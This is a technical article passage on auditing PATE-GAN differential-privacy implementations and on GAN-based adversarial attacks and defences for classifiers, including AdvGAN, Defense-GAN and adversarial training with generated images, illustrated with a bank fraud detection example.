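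An audit can refute a guarantee but can't confirm one, since a stronger attack might still refute it. The number of runs also limits how high a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ the audit can establish. If the attack makes no mistakes in 400 runs with the record and 400 without it, each error rate could still be as high as 0.9%, so the lower bound is only about 4.7. An audit of that size can't refute a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 5. Refuting a claim of 10 would take a perfect attack and more than 80,000 runs of each kind, so this kind of test is unlikely to refute a supplier's guarantee as weak as $\varepsilon = 10$.

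### An audit of six implementations

Ganev and colleagues applied this test to six public versions of PATE-GAN in a study published in final form in 2025. Some of PATE-GAN's original creators wrote three of them: the 2019 code, a 2021 update, and the version in the synthcity library. The other three come from the Alan Turing Institute, Borealis AI and OpenDP's SmartNoise library.

They also trained fraud detectors on the synthetic output and tested them on real rows. The source data was a public table of 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. The AUC measures how well a detector ranks fraudulent payments above legitimate ones. The last column shows the average shortfall from the original paper's results on four datasets, as a share of that paper's margin over guessing.

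| Implementation | Privacy violations | Fraud detectors' AUC | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 code | 6 | 0.500 | 25% |
| 2021 update | 3 | 0.500 | 51% |
| synthcity | 3 | 0.517 | 34% |
| Turing Institute | 4 | 0.500 | 77% |
| Borealis AI | 2 | 0.630 | 28% |
| SmartNoise | 1 | 0.736 | 27% |
| Original paper's result | – | 0.874 | – |
| Real rows | – | 0.818 | – |

With three of the implementations, all twelve types of detector scored exactly 0.5, probably because the synthetic tables had only one label. Even the better scores are inflated, because Ganev and colleagues, like the original paper, reported the best of 25 synthetic tables. Selecting the best table would also weaken privacy in practice. The 25 tables came from five trained models, so a bank that released the best one could incur a privacy loss of up to five times the stated $\varepsilon$.

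The comparison with the original paper is less reliable than it looks in the table. The paper's synthetic rows scored higher on fraud than Ganev and colleagues' real rows did, so different test conditions must explain part of the gap. The 25% for the 2019 code is also doubtful. The published averages can be reproduced only if shortfalls are measured as a percentage of the paper's margin over guessing and improvements as a percentage of its whole score. When both are measured on the same scale, the 2019 code comes out about 3% ahead of the paper because of one set of speech recordings. That code has no working privacy protection, though, so its accuracy doesn't show what private training can achieve.

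To audit privacy, Ganev and colleagues trained 24,000 models, all with a claimed $\varepsilon$ of 1, and ran two attacks that needed only the synthetic rows. They tested the first on medical records from 858 women, targeting a patient whose record was unlike the others. This attack used a classifier to predict whether she was in the training data from simple statistics of each synthetic column, such as its minimum, maximum and mean. The second attack was tested on an artificial worst case, a table with four identical records and one different one. The paper gives the measured values of $\varepsilon$ only in a chart, but all twelve are far above the claimed 1.

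### Where the code goes wrong

One bug in the 2019 code is that the calculation involving $\delta$ used `^` instead of `**`. In Python, `10 ** 2` means ten squared, or 100, while `10 ^ 2` compares the binary digits of the two numbers and gives 8, so the code underestimated how much one record could matter. Correcting the symbol wouldn't make this version private, because it has no teachers. A single discriminator sees all the data, and nothing tracks the privacy budget.

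The synthcity version has teachers but doesn't keep their data separate. Each teacher draws a fresh sample from the whole table in every round, so every teacher is eventually trained on every record. One payment can change all ten votes, but the noise is only large enough to hide a change in one. In the worst case, the privacy loss per label is ten times the $\varepsilon$ that the software records. A second bug makes the privacy accountant severely underestimate the loss, so training continues after the privacy budget has run out.

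Four of the six versions also read the smallest and largest values of each column from the real data without adding noise. If the Lisbon payment is the largest in the bank's table, the software scales its synthetic amounts to a range that ends at exactly 7,312 euros.

Ganev and colleagues reported the problems to the developers in June 2024, with the relevant lines of code and possible corrections. By February 2025, the developers had fixed none of the problems. Both synthcity and SmartNoise had more than 4,500 downloads a month. Anyone who plans to use one of these libraries should check whether the reports are still open.

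These bugs change how earlier results should be interpreted. Ward and colleagues found that PATE-GAN can fail to protect privacy, but they ran the synthcity code, so their finding applies to that code rather than the method. The same is true of van Breugel and colleagues, who, according to Ganev and colleagues, found synthcity's PATE-GAN less private under their attack than the unprotected CTGAN.

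The PATE-GAN method itself may also be at fault. SmartNoise splits the data correctly, and its only listed violation is an accountant that greatly overestimates the privacy spent. That alone should make training stop too early and leak less than the guarantee allows, yet the audit found a large leak in SmartNoise too. Ganev and colleagues suspect the cause is differences between PATE-GAN's privacy analysis and PATE's. For example, PATE-GAN's analysis is inconsistent about how the noise parameter relates to the amount of noise, and it omits a condition that one of PATE's theorems requires. They left the question for future work, so even a faithful implementation may leak more than its reported $\varepsilon$ allows.

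### Private GANs against noisy summary tables

The main alternative uses marginals and doesn't need a neural network. A marginal is a table of counts for a few columns, such as the number of payments for each combination of merchant type and fraud label. *dpmm* (2025), which presents a library of marginal-based methods, describes three steps: select the most useful marginals, add noise to their counts, and generate rows that agree with the noisy counts.

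Releasing every combination of columns would spread the data so thinly that the noise would obscure it, so the methods release only some combinations and differ mainly in how they select them. According to *Synthetic Tabular Data*, PrivBayes builds a network in which each column depends on a few others. MST instead connects the columns in a tree that follows the strongest associations.

For ordinary tables, methods based on marginals have a stronger record than GANs. Li, Zhang and Wang (2021) report that a private GAN won a NIST competition for concepts, ahead of their own proposal, which used marginals. But they argue that GANs are unlikely to do better on tables, because marginals provide the most information for a given privacy loss. They were defending their own approach, but later results mostly support them. *dpmm* notes that PrivBayes, MST and AIM ranked among the best in NIST's contest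 for working software, and that government agencies have used such methods to release census data.

Other evidence favours GANs for tables with many columns. Ganev and colleagues cite several benchmarks in which PATE-GAN was among the best for training classifiers, though not at reproducing the data's statistics. Another study found that PATE-GAN couldn't beat simple baselines, but it used only tables with fewer than 25 columns. The favourable benchmarks have a serious flaw, because they used the 2019, synthcity and SmartNoise versions of PATE-GAN, which all leak more than their stated guarantees allow. PATE-GAN was therefore tested with less privacy than its rivals supposedly had. The rivals' privacy is also uncertain, since *dpmm* warns of known vulnerabilities in popular open-source versions of PrivBayes, MST and AIM.

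Neither approach does well with rare groups. Suppose the bank releases ten marginals with a total $\varepsilon$ of 1. If each gets a tenth of the budget, simple noise changes each count by 10 on average. The 50 electronics frauds would still stand out, but the three charity frauds could easily disappear. Noise also adds frauds that never happened. If 95 other merchant types have no fraud at all, about half of them would get a positive count, averaging 10, which adds about 475 false cases to the 100 real ones. Better methods divide the budget more cleverly and make the totals agree. This removes many of the false cases but can't identify which small counts were real.

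With PATE-GAN, the three charity frauds can be in the training data of at most three of the ten teachers. The other seven train without any charity frauds and will tend to vote that such a record is generated. The student would then learn from the majority vote to reject charity frauds, even without any noise.

A bank whose data has a few dozen columns should therefore try a marginal method first. A private GAN is easier to justify for images, or for a very large table with hundreds of columns. For frauds as rare as charity donations, the bank may not be able to get both a strong guarantee and good coverage with any method.

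### Judging a supplier's claim

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published as NIST Special Publication 800-226, organises the factors to consider in a pyramid and lists "privacy hazards", or common mistakes in applying the mathematics. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. The definition of differential privacy doesn't support that promise, since even $\varepsilon = 1$ allows an attacker's confidence to rise from 50% to 73%.

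One of the hazards is that synthetic data made without differential privacy may be open to attack. Tumult Labs' *Generate accurate, realistic synthetic data with an unmatched privacy guarantee* quotes this passage to promote the company's own product. The passage is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that any particular product works. In a 2023 talk on the draft guidelines, Near and colleagues added that noise affects small groups more and that differential privacy doesn't necessarily protect stored data, so the bank still has to guard its original table.

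The bank should ask a supplier for $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ together, and ask what counts as one record. The stated budget should cover everything the supplier did with the real data, such as testing settings, choosing the best of several models and reading the range of each column. If someone has audited the software, the bank should also ask for the highest $\varepsilon$ that the audit could have detected.

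A few tests can expose broken software without thousands of training runs. The bank can train the generator with several values of $\varepsilon$ and compare the results. Quality should generally improve as $\varepsilon$ rises, because a larger privacy budget means less noise. On data from epilepsy patients, Ganev and colleagues found consistent improvement only with synthcity and the 2019 code, which doesn't use PATE. With the 2021 update and the Turing Institute's version, accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing when $\varepsilon$ rose above 1. Unusually good results are also suspicious. On images of handwritten digits, the two versions without teachers did far better than the other four.

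Erb and Fitzsimons report in *Privacy in theory, bugs in practice* that the bugs are rarely in the noise mechanisms and more often in the code that connects them. Their team's tool runs a program on two tables that differ in one record, using the same random numbers both times, and measures how far the difference spreads inside the program. The bank could run a similar check on PATE-GAN by logging which rows each teacher receives. If any payment reaches more than one teacher, the stated $\varepsilon$ is wrong.

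## Attacking the trained model with GAN-crafted inputs, and hardening it

Differential privacy limits what the bank's synthetic rows can reveal about its customers, but it doesn't stop a thief from fooling the detector the bank trains on those rows. The thief can use a GAN whose loss rewards inputs that a target model misclassifies, rather than useful training data. Simpler attacks also exist, and the GAN should be judged by what it adds to them.

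### Attacks that follow the target's gradient

Ordinary training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters. An attacker who has the model can compute the gradient with respect to the input instead, which shows how to change each pixel to make the answer worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction. For an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ and a classifier $f$,

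$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \text{loss}(f(x), y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves up or down by $\epsilon$, which here limits the change and is unrelated to the privacy budget. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, which a person hardly notices.

The small changes add up because they all push the score in the same direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If the classifier's score gives each a weight of 0.01, changing every number by 0.031 in its worst direction shifts the score by $3072 \times 0.01 \times 0.031$, or about 0.96. Random noise of the same size typically shifts it by about 0.02, because most of the changes cancel out.

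Stronger versions take several smaller steps, recompute the gradient after each, and keep the total change within the limit. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a variant that follows a running average of past gradients. This variant won both attack categories of a 2017 competition. Optimisation attacks are slower still, and search separately for a small but effective change to each image.

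### How AdvGAN crafts a change

AdvGAN, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced, trains a generator to find the change in one pass. The generator $G$ takes a real image $x$ and returns a change $G(x)$, and the attacker submits $x + G(x)$. The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

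- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\ell_f(x + G(x), t)]$ is the target classifier's own loss, computed as if the wrong class $t$ were correct. It is low when the classifier answers $t$.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ is the value $V(D,G)$ of the usual GAN game, with the altered image $x + G(x)$ in place of $G(z)$. The discriminator learns to tell altered images from real ones, so the generator has to keep its images realistic.
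- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\max(0, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)]$ is zero while the overall size of the change stays below $c$ and grows beyond that.

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much realism and keeping the change to the input small matter compared with fooling the target. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a version of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ that stops falling as soon as the classifier scores $t$ above every other class. Making the classifier more confident in its mistake doesn't reduce the loss any further, so more training makes the input more realistic and the change smaller instead.

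On handwritten digits, the full loss fooled the classifier 98.3% of the time, compared with 91.1% without the discriminator and 86.2% with a plain penalty on perturbation size in place of both other terms. The higher success rate with the discriminator is odd, because the discriminator adds a realism requirement to the attack. Dropping a term also changes the balance between those that remain, so the experiment can't separate the discriminator's effect from that of the loss weights.

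Training the generator requires the target's gradients, but using it afterwards doesn't. Xiao and colleagues call this setting semi-whitebox.

An attacker without the model file can train a substitute to imitate the target model's outputs and then attack the substitute. Xiao and colleagues did this in two ways. In the static version, the attacker trains the substitute once, on the target's outputs for ordinary images. In the dynamic version, the attacker repeatedly submits the newest altered images to the target and retrains the substitute on the outputs.

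| Target | Accuracy on ordinary images | Fooled, static substitute | Fooled, dynamic substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, model A | 99.0% | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Digits, model B | 99.2% | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Digits, model C | 99.1% | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 92.4% | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 95.0% | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The static version worked best against model C, which had the same design as the substitute. The dynamic version works much better on unfamiliar designs, but it has to keep querying the target, and the paper doesn't say how many queries it used. A photo service might answer them all, but a bank would soon block the cards used to make them.

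People couldn't spot the altered images. Xiao and colleagues made 100 altered photographs at a higher resolution, all of which fooled the target classifier, and showed each beside its original for two seconds. Fifty online workers judged the altered one more realistic 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would give.

### The defences that AdvGAN faced in 2018

Xiao and colleagues also attacked classifiers with three kinds of adversarial training, which adds crafted inputs with correct labels to the training data. One used FGSM inputs, another added FGSM inputs crafted against other models, and the iterative kind used inputs from a many-step attack. Some of the success rates were:

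| Target and training | FGSM | Optimisation | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits B, FGSM training | 6.0% | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| Digits B, iterative training | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| Digits C, FGSM training | 2.7% | 3.0% | 18.7% |
| Digits C, iterative training | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, FGSM training | 13.1% | 11.9% | 16.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet, iterative training | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.5% |

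AdvGAN did best in 14 of the 15 combinations tested. In their review, Wiyatno and colleagues mistakenly object that the defended models had trained only on FGSM inputs, and that the result might therefore not hold more widely. The original paper also includes iterative training, which they mention a few sentences earlier.

The test was too narrow for a different reason. Xiao and colleagues generated the images for all three attacks against the undefended model, assuming the attacker knew of no defence, and then tested the defended models on them. The table therefore shows how well the images transfer from one model to another, but little about how a defended model would fare against an attacker who trains the generator on it directly.

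In the CIFAR-10 rows, iterative training also looks like the weaker defence against every attack. This is probably partly because adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so the model makes more mistakes whatever the attacker does. The paper doesn't report the defended models' accuracy on those images.

One experiment directly attacked a defended model, a digit classifier hardened by iterative training that researchers had published for a public challenge. AdvGAN lowered its accuracy to 88.93%, compared with 91.69% for an optimisation attack, 93.66% for PGD and 95.23% for FGSM. In 2018 that was a good result for both the attack and the defence. AdvGAN had fooled an undefended classifier 98% of the time, but the defended one misread only 11% of the digits, including any it would have misread without the attack.

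### Generators and gradients compared

The clearest advantage of a generator is speed. Xiao and colleagues report that crafting 1,000 inputs took more than three hours by optimisation, 0.06 seconds with FGSM and under 0.01 seconds with AdvGAN. The AdvGAN time excludes training the generator.

In *NODE-AdvGAN*, Xie, Wu and He (2024) compare a larger group of attacks. Their method replaces AdvGAN's generator with a small network that changes the image in five steps, each starting from the previous step's output. This imitates a many-step gradient attack, except that the network learns the steps in training. A variant, NODE-AdvGAN-T, trains with changes limited to 10/255 and then attacks with the full limit of 15/255. The table shows how often each attack fooled CIFAR-10 classifiers that had no adversarial training. The fourth column of figures is for images crafted against VGG16 and used on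 DenseNet121, which has a different design.

| Attack | VGG16 | ResNet34 | DenseNet121 | VGG16 images on DenseNet121 | Seconds for 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.3% | 56.0% | 39.9% | 41.6% | 2.60 |
| Iterative FGSM | 90.5% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 27.6% | 17.10 |
| Iterative with momentum | 81.9% | 85.9% | 63.2% | 52.0% | 17.19 |
| Iterative with look-ahead | 90.3% | 97.5% | 72.7% | 50.1% | 17.28 |
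| AdvGAN | 97.1% | 86.9% | 74.7% | 34.7% | 0.12 |
| NODE-AdvGAN | 97.5% | 89.4% | 87.1% | 40.6% | 1.08 |
| NODE-AdvGAN-T | 96.5% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 65.9% | 1.08 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that their models improve significantly on all the gradient attacks. The table only partly supports this, since the look-ahead attack beat every generator on ResNet34. The gradient attacks also look undertuned. Each took ten steps. With nearly twice the usual limit, a thorough attack on an undefended image classifier would normally succeed on almost every image, not 73% of them.

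The newest generator, NODE-AdvGAN-T, stands out for how well its attacks transfer to another model. The plain iterative attack fooled VGG16 on 90.5% of images, but only 27.6% of them fooled DenseNet121, fewer than with crude FGSM. NODE-AdvGAN-T more than doubled that transfer rate. Wiyatno and colleagues report the same weakness in iterative attacks from earlier work, which attributed it to overfitting to the model under attack.

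That comparison somewhat favours it, though. Xie and colleagues chose the limit of 10/255 by trying 15 values and measuring how often the resulting images fooled three other classifiers, all of which reappear in their transfer results. DenseNet121 wasn't one of the three, but its close relative DenseNet169 was. The gradient attacks received no such tuning, and a real attacker can't check which setting works best on a target without querying it. Training under a tight limit helped the original AdvGAN too, so most of the benefit may not depend on the new generator.

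The value of this speed depends on how many inputs are needed. The generators trained for 150 passes through 50,000 images, which required computing the target's gradient about 7.5 million times. A ten-step attack computes it ten times per image, so by this rough count, training the generator takes as much computation as attacking 750,000 images with the ten-step method. The speed is therefore more useful to someone who needs millions of crafted inputs than to a thief with three stolen cards. Xiao and colleagues suggested using AdvGAN to make adversarial training faster, but the classifier changes throughout such training, so the generator would have to be updated too. The leading methods still use PGD.

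### Malware and network traffic

Hu and Tan applied the idea to malware in 2017 with a method called MalGAN. Xiao and colleagues describe it as using a GAN to construct malware examples that evade a detector, without access to the detector's internals. The claim alarmed people because malware detectors face real attackers who have money at stake.

The main objection is that the generator alters only the summary that a malware detector of this kind reads, such as a list of the system functions a program uses, and does not produce a program. Image attacks avoid this problem because any list of pixel values is already an image. If the new summary leaves out a function that the malware needs, no working version of the malware matches it. Even when the summary only adds functions, someone still has to build the program, run it, and confirm that it does what it did before. A success rate for altered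 summaries can therefore greatly overstate the danger.

Network records have the same problem. Suppose one record lists 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average packet size of 500 bytes. A generator that adjusts each column separately might return 10 packets, 5,000 bytes and an average of 120. No traffic could produce that record, and a one-line consistency check would reject it. The discriminator makes such combinations less likely but can't rule them out. Some columns also describe the other computer's replies, which the attacker doesn't control. The altered traffic must also still carry out the attack. Slowing a flood of requests to one a minute may make it look harmless, but it would no longer overwhelm its target.

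Impossible records can also mislead defenders. A team that trains its detector to withstand them spends effort defending against attacks that nobody can carry out, and may take a good test score as evidence that the detector is safe from feasible attacks.

### Defense-GAN and other ways of cleaning inputs

A GAN can also serve the defence. In Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues proposed in 2018, the defender trains a generator on ordinary images. When an input $x$ arrives, the defender searches for the latent vector whose output comes closest to it,

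$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|^2$$

and gives the classifier $G(z^*)$ in place of $x$. A generator that has learned only realistic images shouldn't be able to reproduce the attacker's carefully arranged noise, so the noise disappears on the way.

The defence has two weaknesses. First, an attacker who knows about the cleaning step can look for a latent vector whose output resembles the real image but still fools the classifier. The search will reproduce that output faithfully, so the cleaning won't remove the attack. Second, the search makes the gradient hard to follow, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Ordinary gradient attacks fail, but attackers who approximate the gradient or do without it still succeed. Wiyatno and colleagues call this gradient masking, and report that a group of defences accepted for one 2018 conference turned out to depend on it shortly after they were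 accepted.

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) list Defense-GAN among the techniques that such adaptive attacks have broken, in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) report in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* that these attacks have also broken most defences that move inputs closer to what a generative model has learned.

The idea has since returned with diffusion models, which add noise to the input and then remove it. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) say in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* that this takes tens of times the usual computation for every input. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) say in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that adaptive attacks can exploit the randomness in these methods too. Defense-GAN relies on both randomness and a search while the model is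 running. RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, excludes defences that use either, because attackers often break them and testing them fairly takes a lot of computation.

If mode collapse has removed charity donations from the generator's output, the bank's cleaning step would also turn an honest donation into something else, perhaps a fuel purchase.

### How a defender should test a detector

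A test has to begin with what the attacker may change. For images the usual answer is a limit such as 8/255 on every pixel, which is easy to apply but means little for a payment. The bank can go through its columns one at a time:

| Column | Can the thief choose it? | Rule for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Yes | Large enough for the theft to be worthwhile |
| Merchant and hour | Yes | Any combination that exists in real payments |
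| Cardholder's age and home country | No | Leave unchanged |
| Number of payments today | Only by making payments | Recalculate after every payment |

Only fraudulent payments need altering, since a thief has no reason to make an honest payment look suspicious. Before altered payments count as successful attacks, a program should check that each one's columns are consistent, and an investigator should review a sample to confirm that a thief could have made the payments and profited from them.

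The bank then needs several kinds of attack, because each misses some weaknesses. Gradient attacks don't work directly on a random forest, whose output changes in jumps, so the bank should include random search, a search that uses only the detector's decisions, and inputs crafted against a substitute model. It should count a fraud as caught only if the detector withstands every attack on it. Suppose the detector catches 100 frauds in their original form, and three attacks fool it on 12, 20 and 15 of them. If 31 different frauds get past it in total, the detector's score is 69%, whereas averaging over the three attacks would give 84%. AutoAttack, the standard test for images, combines four attacks in this way.

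Crafting a thousand versions of each fraud doesn't make the 69% figure more precise, because they all start from the same 100 payments. The standard error is still nearly five percentage points.

The attacker in the test must know about the defence. If the bank has retrained its detector, it should craft the inputs again against the new detector. If it has added a cleaning step or a consistency check, the attack should include that step. The 2018 defence results were so hard to interpret because the images had been crafted against the old model.

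An attack may have failed for technical reasons, and the detector may not be robust, if a single-step attack beats one with many steps or an attacker without the model file beats one who has it. The same is true if loosening the limit on changes to the input doesn't let more inputs fool the detector, or if removing the limit doesn't let almost all of them through. In the table from Xiao and colleagues, FGSM, a single-step attack, fooled one defended digit classifier 9% of the time, while the slow optimisation attack fooled it 3% of the time. A tester who saw that result today should suspect a fault in the attack before crediting the defence.

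### Adding generated images to adversarial training

Adversarial training has lasted better than the cleaning methods. It looks for parameters $\theta$ that do well on the worst permitted version of each training item:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|x_i' - x_i\| \le \epsilon} \text{loss}(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i)$$

As the classifier changes, PGD recomputes the approximate worst-case perturbations used to train it. This adversarial training needs far more data than ordinary training. With only 50,000 images, the classifier starts to memorise the crafted versions, and its robustness on new images falls while its training loss is still improving.

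Extra data for adversarial training could come from a generator. Gowal and colleagues took several generators trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, drew a million images from each, and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. They then ran adversarial training on the real and generated images together. Sehwag and colleagues used a similar method with their own settings. Robust accuracy here is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after AutoAttack alters them by up to 8/255.

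| Source of the extra images | FID | Robust accuracy, Gowal and colleagues | Robust accuracy, Sehwag and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.4% | 53.1% |
| Bell curve fitted to the pixels of each class | 117.6 | 55.4% | – |
| Autoencoder (VDVAE) | 26.4 | 55.5% | – |
| BigGAN | 13.8 | 56.0% | – |
| StyleGAN family | 2.6 | 58.2% | 52.5% |
| Diffusion model (DDPM) | 3.2 | 60.7% | 60.6% |

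The FID figures come from Gowal and colleagues. Both teams found that training with diffusion images made the classifier harder to fool, by six or seven percentage points. Their results for GANs differed, with a gain of 3.7 points from StyleGAN2 images in one study and a loss of 0.6 from StyleGAN images in the other.

A likely reason is the mixture of real and generated images. Gowal and colleagues tuned the share of real images for each generator and found that the best share differed, while Sehwag and colleagues report a single weight for their experiments. A GAN's images seem to help when real ones keep enough influence and to do harm otherwise. The loss of 0.6 may also be due to chance, since ten identical runs by Gowal and colleagues varied by about 0.4.

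### Why diffusion images helped more

StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the diffusion model but still helped less, so realism alone can't explain the difference. Gowal and colleagues looked at whether each generated image's nearest neighbour was a training image, a test image or another generated image. A perfect generator's images would split evenly among the three groups. The diffusion model's shares were 29%, 29% and 42%. For BigGAN, 70% of the images were closest to another BigGAN image, so they were too much alike or too far from anything real. Blends of two training images, a popular way to enlarge a dataset, had the opposite problem, as 90% were closest to a training image and so added little that was new.

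Gowal and colleagues argue that, in theory, generated data is good enough for a sufficiently large classifier if three conditions hold. The model that labels the images must be accurate, the generator must not produce images that are already adversarial to that model, and every realistic kind of image must have some chance of appearing. Realism isn't one of the conditions, which helps explain why even blurred images drawn from a bell curve raised robust accuracy by a point. In practice, the labels needn't be perfect. Robust accuracy was still 58.2% with a labelling model that was right only 74% of the time.

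Sehwag and colleagues propose a measure, ARC, that predicts which generator will help. They trained discriminators to tell generated images from real ones while an attacker altered the images by up to $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ grows, accuracy falls towards the 50% of guessing, and it falls sooner when the generated images are closer to the real ones. ARC is the area between the curve of accuracy against $\epsilon$ and the 50% line. Ordinary discriminators can't be used to compare generators this way, because even a small one could tell the output of every generator they tried from real images almost perfectly.

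To check it, they trained classifiers on a million images from a single generator, with no real images at all. Four of the seven generators were:

| Training images | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real images | – | – | 48.7% |
| Diffusion model | 3.2 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.9 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| A Wasserstein GAN | 13.0 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.6 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

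Unlike FID, ARC ranked all seven generators correctly. That is a small sample from one dataset, but ARC also has some theoretical support. Sehwag and colleagues prove that a classifier's average robustness on real data differs from its average robustness on synthetic data by at most the Wasserstein distance between the two, computed within each class. The proof assumes that both datasets contain the classes in the same proportions, which isn't true of a table with 900 extra frauds.

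This experiment most closely matches the position of an outside firm that receives only synthetic data. All six GANs left the classifier easier to fool than 50,000 real images did, even with 20 times as many images. Only the diffusion model made it harder to fool. Whether generated data helps therefore depends on the generator, on whether real data stays in the mixture, and on the training method. All these studies trained on crafted versions of the generated images, so they give no reason to expect protection from simply adding synthetic items to ordinary training.

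The GANs in these comparisons date from 2021 or earlier. The newer R3GAN has about the same FID on CIFAR-10 as the diffusion model that later set the record. But FID was a poor predictor of robustness, so an experiment would be needed to tell whether training on R3GAN's images improves robustness as much.

### The best results so far, and what they cost

With 100 million diffusion images and a larger network, Gowal and colleagues reached 66.1%, compared with 57.1% for the same network without those images. An earlier model trained on extra real photographs had reached 65.9%. Wang and colleagues then used a better diffusion model, whose images looked no different to the eye, and reached 70.7% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Their classifier also classified 93.3% of ordinary images correctly, up from 88.7%. They report that with the new images, robustness no longer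 fell late in training.

In February 2026, Huang, Chen and Lin still described this recipe as the state-of-the-art framework. They add a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of the diffusion model, and report consistent gains on three image datasets.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, published between 2018 and 2024. The most robust classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly and 75.3% under attack, so an attacker can fool it on about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. The best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of unaltered images right, and Bunzel criticizes papers on robustness for rarely mentioning this baseline. Part of the gap comes from the robust classifiers' older network designs. The robust classifiers were still less accurate than ordinary ones of the same or a similar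 design, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

Larger networks and more generated images won't close the gap completely. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work on CIFAR-10 in which robust accuracy levels off near 90%. One reason is that some altered images no longer clearly show their original class, and they fool people too.

The bank will reach such a ceiling much sooner. It can harden its detector with altered synthetic frauds as well as altered real ones. None of these studies tried this on tables, though, and altering synthetic frauds can't protect against a kind of fraud the generator never produces. Every disguised fraud in the training table also makes some honest payments look more suspicious. If the false-alarm rate rises by one percentage point, the detector will stop 99 more honest payments out of every 9,900.

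In the extreme case, a thief buys 38 euros of groceries at the cardholder's usual supermarket at the usual hour. The row for this transaction is identical to one for a legitimate purchase, so no training data, real or synthetic, can help a detector tell them apart. The bank can only make such thefts unprofitable, for example by capping how much can be spent on a card before the customer has to enter a PIN.
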